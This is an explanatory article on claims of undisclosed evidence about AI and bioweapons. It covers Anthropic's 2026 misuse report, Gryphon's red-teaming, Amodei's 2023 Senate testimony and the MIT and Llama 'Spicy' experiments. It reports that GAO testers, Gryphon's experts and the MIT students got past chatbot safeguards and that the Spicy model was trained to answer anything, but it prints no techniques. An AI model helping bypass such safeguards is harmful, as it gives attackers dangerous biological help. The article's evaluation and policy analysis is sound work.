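# Claims of undisclosed evidence in the debate over AI and biological weapons

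## What it means to rest a policy claim on evidence that cannot be shown

Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and government officials have warned lawmakers and the public that AI systems could help people make biological weapons. Some have said they hold evidence for the warning but cannot publish it because it is too dangerous, sensitive or secret. Such a warning is a *private-evidence claim*, a public assertion of risk whose maker says that supporting evidence exists but withholds it from the people who are supposed to act on it. Governments made such claims about foreign weapons programmes long before anyone made them about AI. In the AI debate, these claims matter because they often accompany proposals for new laws or for limits on who may use a model, and critics object that outsiders cannot check them.

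A recent example is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that Anthropic judged could support the development of biological weapons. In one, a grant application proposed work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The others concerned avian influenza, toxins, and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic banned the accounts. It named chikungunya and some broad groups of viruses and toxins, but withheld the other specific agents, the specific techniques, the institutions and the countries. It wrote that it did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

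### The four parts of the claim

A claim that rests on private evidence combines an assertion, the withheld evidence, a policy the speaker wants, and a divide between the people who were briefed and everyone else. Anthropic made a fairly modest assertion. It argued that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls to do "dual-use" work, which could serve medicine or weapons, and it did not present this as evidence of an imminent threat. The withheld evidence consists of the conversations with Claude, the account records and the identities behind them. The company wanted AI providers to offer their strongest biological capabilities only to verified users, through trusted-access programmes, and to retain enough data to notice misuse.

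Anthropic shared findings with government authorities and other AI companies. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, named two outside experts who reviewed the report before its release. One of them, the former US assistant secretary of defense Andrew Weber, saw in it "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, a much stronger claim than any Anthropic made. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody could determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country runs such a programme.

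Anthropic left out much of what Koblentz asked for, so readers of the published text cannot settle his disagreement with Weber. *Third-party verification* could in principle settle it. Someone other than the claimant would examine the withheld evidence and report publicly on whether it supports the claim. Volz mentions only a review of the report, which is a weaker check than a review of the conversations behind it.

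People made policy claims based on undisclosed evidence before this case. In 2023, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the US Senate about biological misuse. Speakers have varied a great deal in how much they withhold.

### What speakers withhold, and why

The narrowest kind of withholding is *summary disclosure*, which means publishing a study's conclusion, method and confidence while withholding the hazardous content. A non-biological example comes from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which tested in spring 2026 whether four widely used chatbots would help plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators got past the safeguards of each one in less than twelve hours of testing and assembled plans that the office judged largely viable, also drawing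 on outside sources and their own experience. The office withheld the prompts and bypass methods but published the scenarios, how it assigned chatbots to them, and an acknowledgment that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. A legislator can see from such a summary roughly what was tested, though nobody could use it to repeat the test.

A speaker may also withhold the method. Ho and Berg (2025) make this complaint about many company tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and they doubt that the danger of disclosure explains all of the gaps. In other cases, the size of the result is missing. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and "some" with notable dual-use potential. As Gounder pointed out, the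 company did not say how many had that potential, which matters because three would call for a rather different response from fifteen.

The hardest undisclosed evidence to notice is a study that nobody has mentioned. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed scheme for reporting AI tests, asks developers whether they ran evaluations on earlier versions of a model without reporting them, and which audiences received results at what stage. Unreported studies can create a *selection effect*, a distortion of the public record that arises when some kinds of result are published more often than others. If companies publish alarming findings and leave dull ones unpublished, or the other way round, the record will be misleading even if every item in it is true.

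The reasons for withholding vary as much as the things withheld:

- An *information hazard* is true information whose spread could enable or cause harm. A working laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen is the obvious case.
- Commercial secrecy protects a company's methods and products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's policy that promises information to governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", and found no commitment to share evaluation reports with the public.
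- Classification puts evidence under state control. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, note that a US National Security Memorandum of October 2024 called for classified evaluations of whether AI models could worsen biological threats.
- Privacy was the nearest thing to Anthropic's stated reason in September 2026. The people involved are working scientists, the company wrote, and identifying them or their labs could expose them to harm. That accounts for the missing names and countries better than it accounts for the missing techniques.
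- The evidence may be weak, so that publication would embarrass the speaker. Nobody offers this one aloud.

Classification can keep evidence from AI companies as well as the public. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a document that Anthropic released with an earlier model, in which the company admitted to a limited understanding of the threat actors, partly because of "information access restrictions". A company may know what its model can do but have little idea who would want to do it, while an intelligence agency has the opposite problem, so a briefing from either one would cover only part of the risk.

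An outsider cannot tell from an announcement which of these reasons applies. If a company says its tests produced an alarming result that it cannot release, the withheld material may include a usable protocol, test questions that a competitor would want, a memo that an agency has classified, or customers' private conversations. The result may also come from a study with only eleven volunteers and no comparison group. The reasons can overlap too, since a study can be both hazardous and weak. In that case the speaker is honest about why it stays unpublished but still has very little evidence.

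### A correct answer and a likelier attack

Even a complete set of evidence would not settle a policy claim if it came from tests of the wrong question. Much testing of AI systems for biological risk uses exam questions or *red-teaming*, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful help from a system. Either method can show that a model answered a dangerous question correctly, but not that the model made an attack more likely. That depends on what an attacker could have done without the model and what they could do with its answer.

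The term for the first of these is *uplift*: how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources they already have, such as the internet. If *p*₁ is the chance that someone completes a task with the AI system and everything else available to them, and *p*₀ is the chance with everything else alone, then

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Some developers report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ instead. Both measures depend on *p*₀, which researchers estimate with a *control group* of participants who do the same task without the AI system. Suppose 60% of the people who used a chatbot finished the task. That result is striking if only 10% of the control group finished, but if 58% did, the chatbot made little difference. A speaker who reports only the 60% leaves out the figure needed to interpret it.

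Planning biological work or answering questions about it is also different from doing it in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people carry out the physical work. Much of the skill involved is tacit, meaning that people pick it up through practice. Transformer describes two results that are in tension. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test that the non-profit SecureBio wrote to probe this hands-on knowledge. But when another non-profit, Active Site, set 153 novices to work on biology tasks in a laboratory, some with a chatbot from mid-2025 and some with only the internet, just 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

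The two results show that a model can score excellently on a test without giving people measurable help in the lab, so someone who has seen only the score has not seen evidence of uplift. They do not show that chatbots are harmless. Newer models are stronger, and so few people succeeded in either group that a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

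Uplift is only one factor in the risk of an attack. As a rough model, if *N* people attempt an attack and each has a chance *p* of success, the expected number of successes is *N* × *p*. An AI system that raises *p* from *p*₀ to *p*₁ without changing *N* adds *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀). The evidence on *N* is mildly reassuring, since biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Amodei replies that AI could give expertise to a different population, malicious people of otherwise average ability, and that sooner or later one of them would use it. Both points seem right to some degree, but a transcript of a chatbot's answers could not confirm or refute either.

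Evidence of real use has the same limits. In Anthropic's avian influenza case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a worrying line of work. Anthropic still estimated that the help was mainly clerical, because its filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models.

Developers act on such evidence using *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. When Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out the risks that the level describes, but it did not claim to have demonstrated them. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, but also concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. Those two judgements are compatible, though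 someone who hears only that a model has triggered the safeguards may well take it as proof of danger.

Most claims in this debate concern chatbots, which answer in text and can explain or troubleshoot a procedure. Biological design tools are separate systems that predict protein structures, propose new proteins or, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes them, produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. They take more expertise to use, although chatbots are starting to operate them for users.

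How a developer releases a system also affects what the developer can safely say about it. Anthropic could ban the accounts in its five cases because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot ban users or recall copies. If a researcher publishes a way around a hosted chatbot's safeguards, the company can fix the flaw, but a published way around an open-weight model's safeguards would stay useful for as long as copies of the model exist.

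### Proof as a recipe, and laws that need reasons

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) described a tension in AI publishing between transparency, which helps people hold developers to account, and security, which keeps capabilities from people who would abuse them. Both concerns are stronger in biology than in most subjects.

Those who withhold evidence argue that publishing it could help someone build a weapon. The most persuasive evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen is a record of the model doing so, and any reader able to check that record could also use it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that the results of a test could themselves demonstrate new offensive technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a realistic study of AI assistance in weapons development might breach national security laws or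 the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Critics can then object that the tasks were harmless. Publication is also irreversible, since nobody can withdraw a protocol from the internet, while a government that acts on a false warning can repeal the rule later. On this view, if the public insists on seeing proof before it acts, that proof will have to be either the dangerous document or an attack.

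Critics argue that a law binds people who never saw the secret evidence behind it, such as a virologist who loses access to a research tool or a developer who may no longer publish a model. Those people are entitled to reasons they can examine and contest, and so are the legislators who must weigh such burdens against the danger. Science works on a similar principle. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of open sharing and organised scepticism, under which a finding earns belief by surviving other people's attempts to disprove it. A secret finding never faces that test, so an honest mistake in it can persist as policy. It would be rash to assume that someone else has checked it, since independent checks may be rare even in fields with less reason for secrecy. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment,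 where most work involves no dangerous biological information, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though the sample is tiny and he coded it alone. The public has even less to rely on in biosecurity, because no US government policy requires developers to have their models assessed for biological risks, as Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security observed after Anthropic's report.

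## Anthropic's White House and Senate briefings in 2023

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small box of test tubes into a White House meeting to warn officials about AI and biological weapons. He headed Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that Anthropic had hired to test its models. That July, Amodei outlined the test results to the Senate and offered the details in private. The box and the tests were separate pieces of evidence, although some later accounts treat them as one.

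### The box of test tubes

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande wanted to show officials how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) calls the box a prop and places the briefing in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. The spring date comes from *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a second-hand account.

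The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives more detail about the origin of the tubes. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave accurate instructions and outlined which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, and a colleague took it to the White House. The newspaper does not name the colleague, but the details match Casagrande's visit so closely that this is almost certainly the same event.

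The sources disagree about the chatbot. Hiebert (2025) wrote in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* that Claude had recommended the ingredients. The New York Times is the better source here, because its reporters interviewed the man who filled the tubes. Hiebert may have confused the box with Gryphon's tests of Claude. He also wrote that the demonstration confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now "conceivably" create a weapon of mass destruction. A box of unassembled parts packed by an expert could not confirm even that hedged claim.

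If the chatbot was ChatGPT, the box is not evidence about Anthropic's model. Anthropic commissioned Gryphon's tests of Claude, but neither the New York Times nor Hersman and Nelson say that it commissioned the box.

The officials in the room could see that someone had obtained a dozen tubes, but they would have needed a laboratory to identify the contents and a virologist to judge whether the recipe was complete. A transcript would have let them confirm that a chatbot had named the ingredients, but neither account mentions that they received one. The only conclusive test was to assemble the parts, which nobody should do.

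The box also could not show uplift. Esvelt is an expert who knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one, and the accounts describe no comparison with a novice, or with an expert who had only a search engine. The box most clearly showed that the ingredients were obtainable, which depends at least as much on suppliers as on chatbots. Even that evidence is limited, because the New York Times does not say how Esvelt got the pieces, and suppliers would probably trust an MIT scientist more than a stranger.

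### More than 150 hours with Claude

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), submitted to Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forum on 6 December 2023, describes Gryphon's tests. According to Casagrande, Anthropic approached the firm, which had been working with AI developers since February, to red-team its models. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that an attacker would have to fill, from choosing an agent to using it. Because chatbots' answers vary, the team asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or fabricated answers, but they answered almost all the questions accurately "at least sometimes", and some critical ones nearly always. The statement does not mention the test tubes.

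"At least sometimes" is a weaker result than it sounds. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *q* on each try, independently of the other tries. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

If *q* is 0.2, this comes to about 0.89, so a model that was wrong four times out of five would still get roughly nine questions in ten right at least once. Gryphon's virologists could pick out the correct answer, but an amateur might not know which of the ten answers to believe. Casagrande gave no success rates, so a reader cannot tell whether *q* for a typical question was nearer 0.2 or 0.8.

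Casagrande put more weight on the trend. Working with the developers, Gryphon also tested versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. He thought that a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that a study a year later might find models that could truly aid misuse. The results are decent evidence that answers were improving quickly, but they don't show whether better answers would enable anyone to complete the physical work in a laboratory.

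Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, on 26 July 2023, the day after Amodei testified. The company reported spending more than 150 hours (about four working weeks for one person) over six months with "top biosecurity experts", whom it did not name. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version, and they learned to jailbreak the model, which means phrasing requests to get around its training to refuse.

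Anthropic's main finding was that models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. They did this often in some areas but not in most, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology compared with internet access alone, and could let them do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also reported that output filters and changes in training meaningfully reduced the danger.

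Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and left out the questions, the areas in which the model did well, the scores, the number of experts and the level of performance it would have considered dangerous. When Semafor asked about the findings in November 2023 for *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, the company declined to comment further.

Withholding some of these details is easy to defend, because an attacker could learn where to start from a list of questions on which a model excelled. It is harder to see how an attacker could use the overall percentage of correct answers or the number of experts, and either would have helped a legislator judge the claim.

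The most important gap, however, was in the research itself. Anthropic claimed that its model offered more than the internet did, but listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. The claim of uplift therefore rested on expert judgement without a control group. Casagrande confirmed in December that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison, which he called "a major shortcoming". In an early trial by RAND and Gryphon, teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of a hypothetical attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but there was no significant difference in the science. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because the trial had so few teams.

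A senator who obtained everything Anthropic was withholding in July would have learned a good deal about which questions Claude could answer, but would not have found a measurement of how much it helped.

### What Amodei wrote and what he said

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his prepared text, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a more detailed private briefing. He wrote that Anthropic had already briefed officials in the US government and at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting".

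To accept that last phrase, the reader has to rely on the reaction of people who had seen more. It would be more convincing if Amodei had said how many there were, whether any of them were biologists, and whether they had examined the model's answers or watched a presentation. People can also find a weak result disquieting if the subject is frightening enough. The private briefing had a similar limitation, since a senator who accepted would have heard Anthropic's account of its own evidence, with no outside examiner to assess it.

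Amodei wrote that some steps in misusing biology required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He warned that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing pieces, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

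Amodei predicted a substantial risk that AI would be able to enable an attack by 2026 if developers failed to restrain it. He did not predict an attack, or say that AI would certainly have this capability. Developers, including Anthropic, did add safeguards, so the absence of an attack could not refute him. Reading the forecast as a claim about what a model could do with its safeguards removed makes it testable, but only by someone with access to such a model. Whether the forecast came true depends partly on how one reads it.

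His spoken opening was shorter and blunter. The spoken column below follows Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. That text has some obvious transcription errors (Anthropic appears twice as "philanthropic"), so small differences in wording deserve little weight.

| | Written testimony | Spoken opening |
|---|---|---|
| Models in 2023 | "the first, nascent signs of risk" | "the first nascent signs of danger" |
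| Condition on the forecast | Only if guardrails are absent | None stated |
| Consequence | Could widen the range of actors with the technical capability for a large attack | "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks" |
| Gravity | "extraordinarily grave threats", about AI risks in general | "a grave threat to US national security", about biology in particular |
| Who found the results disquieting | Government officials and people at private research institutes | Government officials |
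| Private briefing for senators | Offered | Not mentioned |

The important difference is that the spoken version left out a condition. Amodei had written about where the technology would head if nobody intervened, but someone who only listened would have heard an unconditional forecast. He had only a few minutes, though, and he mentioned almost immediately afterwards that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models. The senators also had the full text.

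Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, left out Amodei's condition even though he said he had read the witnesses' testimony. Before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal praised the witnesses' "objective fact-based views", then said that a number of them had put the timeline at two years before "we see" some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He dropped the upper end of Amodei's range and presented a substantial risk as something to expect. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described concern among both Democrats and Republicans. Without the underlying results, Amodei's listeners had only his wording to go on, and the claim became a little stronger with each retelling, even though nobody had to misquote him.

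### The policies he asked for, and the witness he cited

Amodei called for "an urgent policy response" and made three recommendations:

- Secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Developers of the most advanced models, Anthropic included, would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- Require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, with national security risks such as biology as the top priority. Amodei acknowledged that this could lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which might be necessary.
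- Fund the science of measuring what AI systems can do, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

These proposals depend on the undisclosed findings to very different degrees. Better measurement would be worth funding even if the findings were wrong, and the case for it is stronger when the existing evidence is weaker. Rivalry between states, which Amodei also invoked, is a separate reason to keep chips and models away from adversaries. Mandatory tests that could block a release or slow a whole industry need the strongest justification, and the case for them relied most on the biological findings. Even so, Amodei had other arguments for testing, and Blumenthal had endorsed a testing and auditing regime before any witness spoke.

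Amodei cited the Senate testimony of Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who he said had "mentioned some similar concerns". In his short statement to the Senate homeland security committee on 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) referred to AI and biological weapons twice. He first listed the design of advanced biological weapons, alongside cyber weapons and disinformation, among several threats for which the country was unprepared. Later, in the last of eight recommendations, he called for more investment in biodefence because AI might help design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". His other recommendations included considering a regulatory framework for AI and requirements to track the powerful computers that run it.

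Matheny offered no data on either point, and the views were his own and not RAND's, according to a footnote. He was worried about AI designing new pathogens, whereas Gryphon had tested whether a chatbot could talk someone through making and using a weapon. On 19 April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told another Senate panel that he lost sleep over the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there were no reliable defences.

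Matheny had served on the White House National Security Council and directed an intelligence research agency, so his concern deserves some weight as expert opinion. But it does not corroborate Anthropic's results, because Amodei's reference leads only to Matheny's concern and not to a second body of evidence.

### The October executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Semafor reported that it instructed the government to create guardrails against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the order also used federal funding to promote screening of synthetic DNA orders. The government later revoked the order, but a subsequent one renewed the screening provision. A Homeland Security official told FedScoop that Biden's order had asked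 the department to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a report to the president. Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

Casagrande showed officials that someone could obtain the parts of a pathogen, and a few months later the White House issued an order that addressed the sale of synthetic DNA. The timing and subject suggest that his briefing may have influenced the order, but there are other possible explanations. Esvelt had been warning lawmakers about synthetic biology for years. Matheny had told two Senate committees about biological weapons by the end of April. Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023) records that Harris and other senior officials met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI,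 Microsoft and Alphabet on 4 May to discuss AI risks.

The documented evidence of influence is more general. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that media reports, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, shaped public discussion and led to policy attention, citing the order as one example. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) describes the warnings as reaching the highest levels of industry and government, including Harris. Both accounts of the climate of opinion are plausible, but neither shows that a particular briefing led to a particular clause. Semafor mentions the order and Harris's speech, then Amodei's testimony, but does not claim that the testimony led to either.

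Anthropic's part in an earlier White House measure is better documented. On 21 July, four days before the hearing, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments that included testing their systems for biological and cybersecurity risks. Anthropic wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for and join in" them. The company therefore lobbied for testing, but the White House might have asked for it anyway.

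Some contacts that might look like influence came too late to affect the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) gathered 51 people on 29 November, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Gryphon, RAND and the National Security Council. After Biden had signed the order, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan sent NIST their advice on carrying it out. A drafter's testimony or the working papers could show whether the box or the red-teaming results changed the text. Without such evidence, a direct effect is conjecture. A reasonable guess is that the briefings added urgency to a concern that several people were already pressing.

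### What a member of the public could verify in 2023

- **Amodei's wording.** The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page offered all three witnesses' written testimony for download, and Hendrix published his transcript four days after the hearing. Anyone who compared them could see that the spoken forecast lacked its condition.
- **Matheny's testimony.** It was public, and a reader could establish in ten minutes that it contained no test results.
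- **The existence of the red-teaming.** Anthropic described the work in July, and Casagrande confirmed Gryphon's part in it before the end of the year. They were client and contractor, so this was not independent confirmation.
- **The lack of an adequate control group.** Anthropic's list of future experiments implied it in July, and Casagrande stated it outright in December.
- **The behaviour of the public version of Claude.** A user could check whether it refused a worrying question. That would not reproduce the experts' results, because they had worked without the public version's safeguards.
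- **The biological provisions of the executive order.** A reader could examine what Biden had ordered, but not which briefings, if any, had persuaded the people who drafted it.
- **The withheld results.** Here the public could verify nothing: neither how often Claude had answered correctly, nor which officials had found the results disquieting, nor what those officials had seen.

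## The 2023 dispute over the evidence against open-weight models

Anthropic's undisclosed results were soon cited in footnotes in an argument about open-weight models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and gave biological weapons as one reason. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, and relied on other people's work for its biology. In early November 2023, a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, published the essay *Propaganda or Science* after following every biology-related citation in the paper that they could find. 1a3orn concluded that none of them gave good evidence for restricting open models. Several of the criticized researchers replied in the comments, and both sides conceded some points.

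### Two tests

1a3orn proposed two tests as a minimum for anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models because of biological weapons. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that a language model can provide information that people could not easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that a lack of such information is a significant obstacle to making these weapons. With atomic bombs, for example, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn cited a paper by a Future of Humanity Institute researcher who thought that developing a working biological weapon was a far greater obstacle than acquiring the basic knowledge.

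A simple model shows how the tests fit together. Suppose an attacker acquires the necessary knowledge with probability *k* and manages everything else, from equipment to laboratory work, with probability *m*. If the two are independent, the chance of success is *k* × *m*. Now suppose a chatbot raises *k* to 0.8, from 0.2 with the internet alone. The chatbot passes the substitution test, and the uplift is

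(0.8 − 0.2) × *m* = 0.6*m*.

The uplift is 0.3 if *m* is 0.5, but only 0.0006 if *m* is 0.001. The ratio of the two success rates is 4 in both cases, so a study that reported only the ratio would not reveal the blocker. The model is crude, since a chatbot that could troubleshoot experiments would also raise *m*. Even an uplift of 0.0006 might justify precautions if a single success could kill millions.

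1a3orn also wanted lawmakers to count the benefits they would be giving up. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and 1a3orn argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm of even a hundred such attacks. A researcher who had worked on one of the disputed experiments answered that anthrax was the wrong comparison, because the worry was a disease that could spread from a single release. 1a3orn replied that the literature used anthrax as an example. That was true of at least one paper, but the researcher's argument was stronger, because lawmakers can learn very little about the harm a pandemic would do from the death toll of the anthrax attacks.

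### What the footnotes contained

Some of the citations were only background. Two were papers on AI systems that carry out chemistry. In one, human experts had built 17 specialised tools for the model. 1a3orn thought anyone able to set up such a system probably did not need the model.

Other citations led to AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds. The only matching passage 1a3orn could find concerned compounds that were "publicly available online", which suggests that the internet would have been as useful as the model.

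1a3orn considered Anthropic's blog post and Amodei's Senate testimony the best of the set, and counted them as "more than zero evidence" that future open models could contribute to the danger. But both rested on Anthropic's interpretation of data that nobody outside the company could see. 1a3orn compared relying on them to making policy because a man who seemed smart had said so. 1a3orn also asked what Anthropic meant by a "small" effect, whether the effect would persist if the attacker also had textbooks or a journal subscription, and whether the experts had spent 150 hours searching the internet as well as 150 hours with the chatbot.

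Anthropic had probably not yet compared its models with a search engine, since it still listed that comparison as future work. 1a3orn was therefore too generous in suggesting that Anthropic's unseen data was the only evidence in the chain of citations that could have shown open models to be fine.

The paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) is an overview with no experiment. It argues that language models "may lower the barriers" to misuse by making existing knowledge more accessible. 1a3orn noted that it leaves open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous topics, and that it describes the risks as still largely speculative. Seger and colleagues had cited it for the statement that capable models "could" make known weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. The citation is technically accurate, but a legislator who saw the footnote would expect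 firmer evidence.

Only one work that Seger and colleagues cited reported an experiment on the question, and that experiment was a classroom exercise. The overview and other policy documents cited the same exercise, so anyone who judged the evidence by counting citations would have counted it several times.

### An hour in an MIT classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". The senior author was Kevin Esvelt, who also filled the test tubes for the White House briefing. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour trying to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. They could use GPT-4 for up to 25 questions, several other chatbots, and search engines on their own devices. The researchers based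 the paper on what each group reported finding.

The chatbots named four potential pandemic viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods, and gave advice on obtaining materials and outside help. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

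That conclusion goes well beyond what an hour of questioning chatbots could show. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the researchers acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They added that none of the four viruses was a likely route to a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly cause one if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and the other three were much less certain to spread. Their methods section calls the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

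The exercise had no control group. Letting the students use search engines was reasonable, but the researchers needed to compare them with groups that had search engines and no chatbots. They did not discuss how much such groups might have found. After a handful of Google searches, 1a3orn thought that most of the alarming material was easy to find, but those searches don't replace a control group, because 1a3orn had read the paper and knew what to look for.

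In the comments, 1a3orn defined evidence for a claim as an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By that definition, the exercise was only weak evidence that chatbots give a large uplift, because the students were likely to succeed whether or not they do. Suppose the students had a 95% chance of finding this material if chatbots give a large uplift, and a 90% chance if a search engine would have done just as well. The ratio of the two is about 1.06, so someone who began 30% confident in a large uplift should end up about 31% confident. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would also produce only a small change. The exercise was better evidence about safeguards, since no control group was needed to show that the chatbots of 2023 refused very little.

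Other people then claimed more than the researchers had. The Decoder's headline, "Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses", was wrong, since nobody in the classroom created anything. The Center for AI Safety, in a passage that 1a3orn quoted, cited the exercise for the claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. Soice and colleagues had written that the students did not have time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol. The step-by-step instructions were in publications that the chatbots had pointed to. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still cited the exercise.

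### Seventeen people and a "Spicy" model

While 1a3orn was writing, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported a second experiment, this time on open-weight models, in *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access*. Esvelt was again the senior author, and several of the researchers worked at SecureBio, the non-profit that later wrote the virology troubleshooting test. The team used two versions of Llama-2-70B, which Meta had released that year. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had further trained the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and the team then trained it on published virology papers.

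Seventeen people took part, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and they could search the web for papers that the models suggested. The team chose this virus partly because most people today have some immunity to it, which limited the harm the study could do.

The participants also had to be open about their pretended malice, although a real attacker would lie. This was meant to simulate requests to a future model with excellent safeguards, which would surely refuse an openly murderous request. Base also refused such requests, so it could stand in for that future model, and Spicy could stand in for the same model after somebody had removed its safeguards. Eleven of the seventeen participants followed the instruction closely. Base almost always refused them, and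 Spicy nearly always tried to help.

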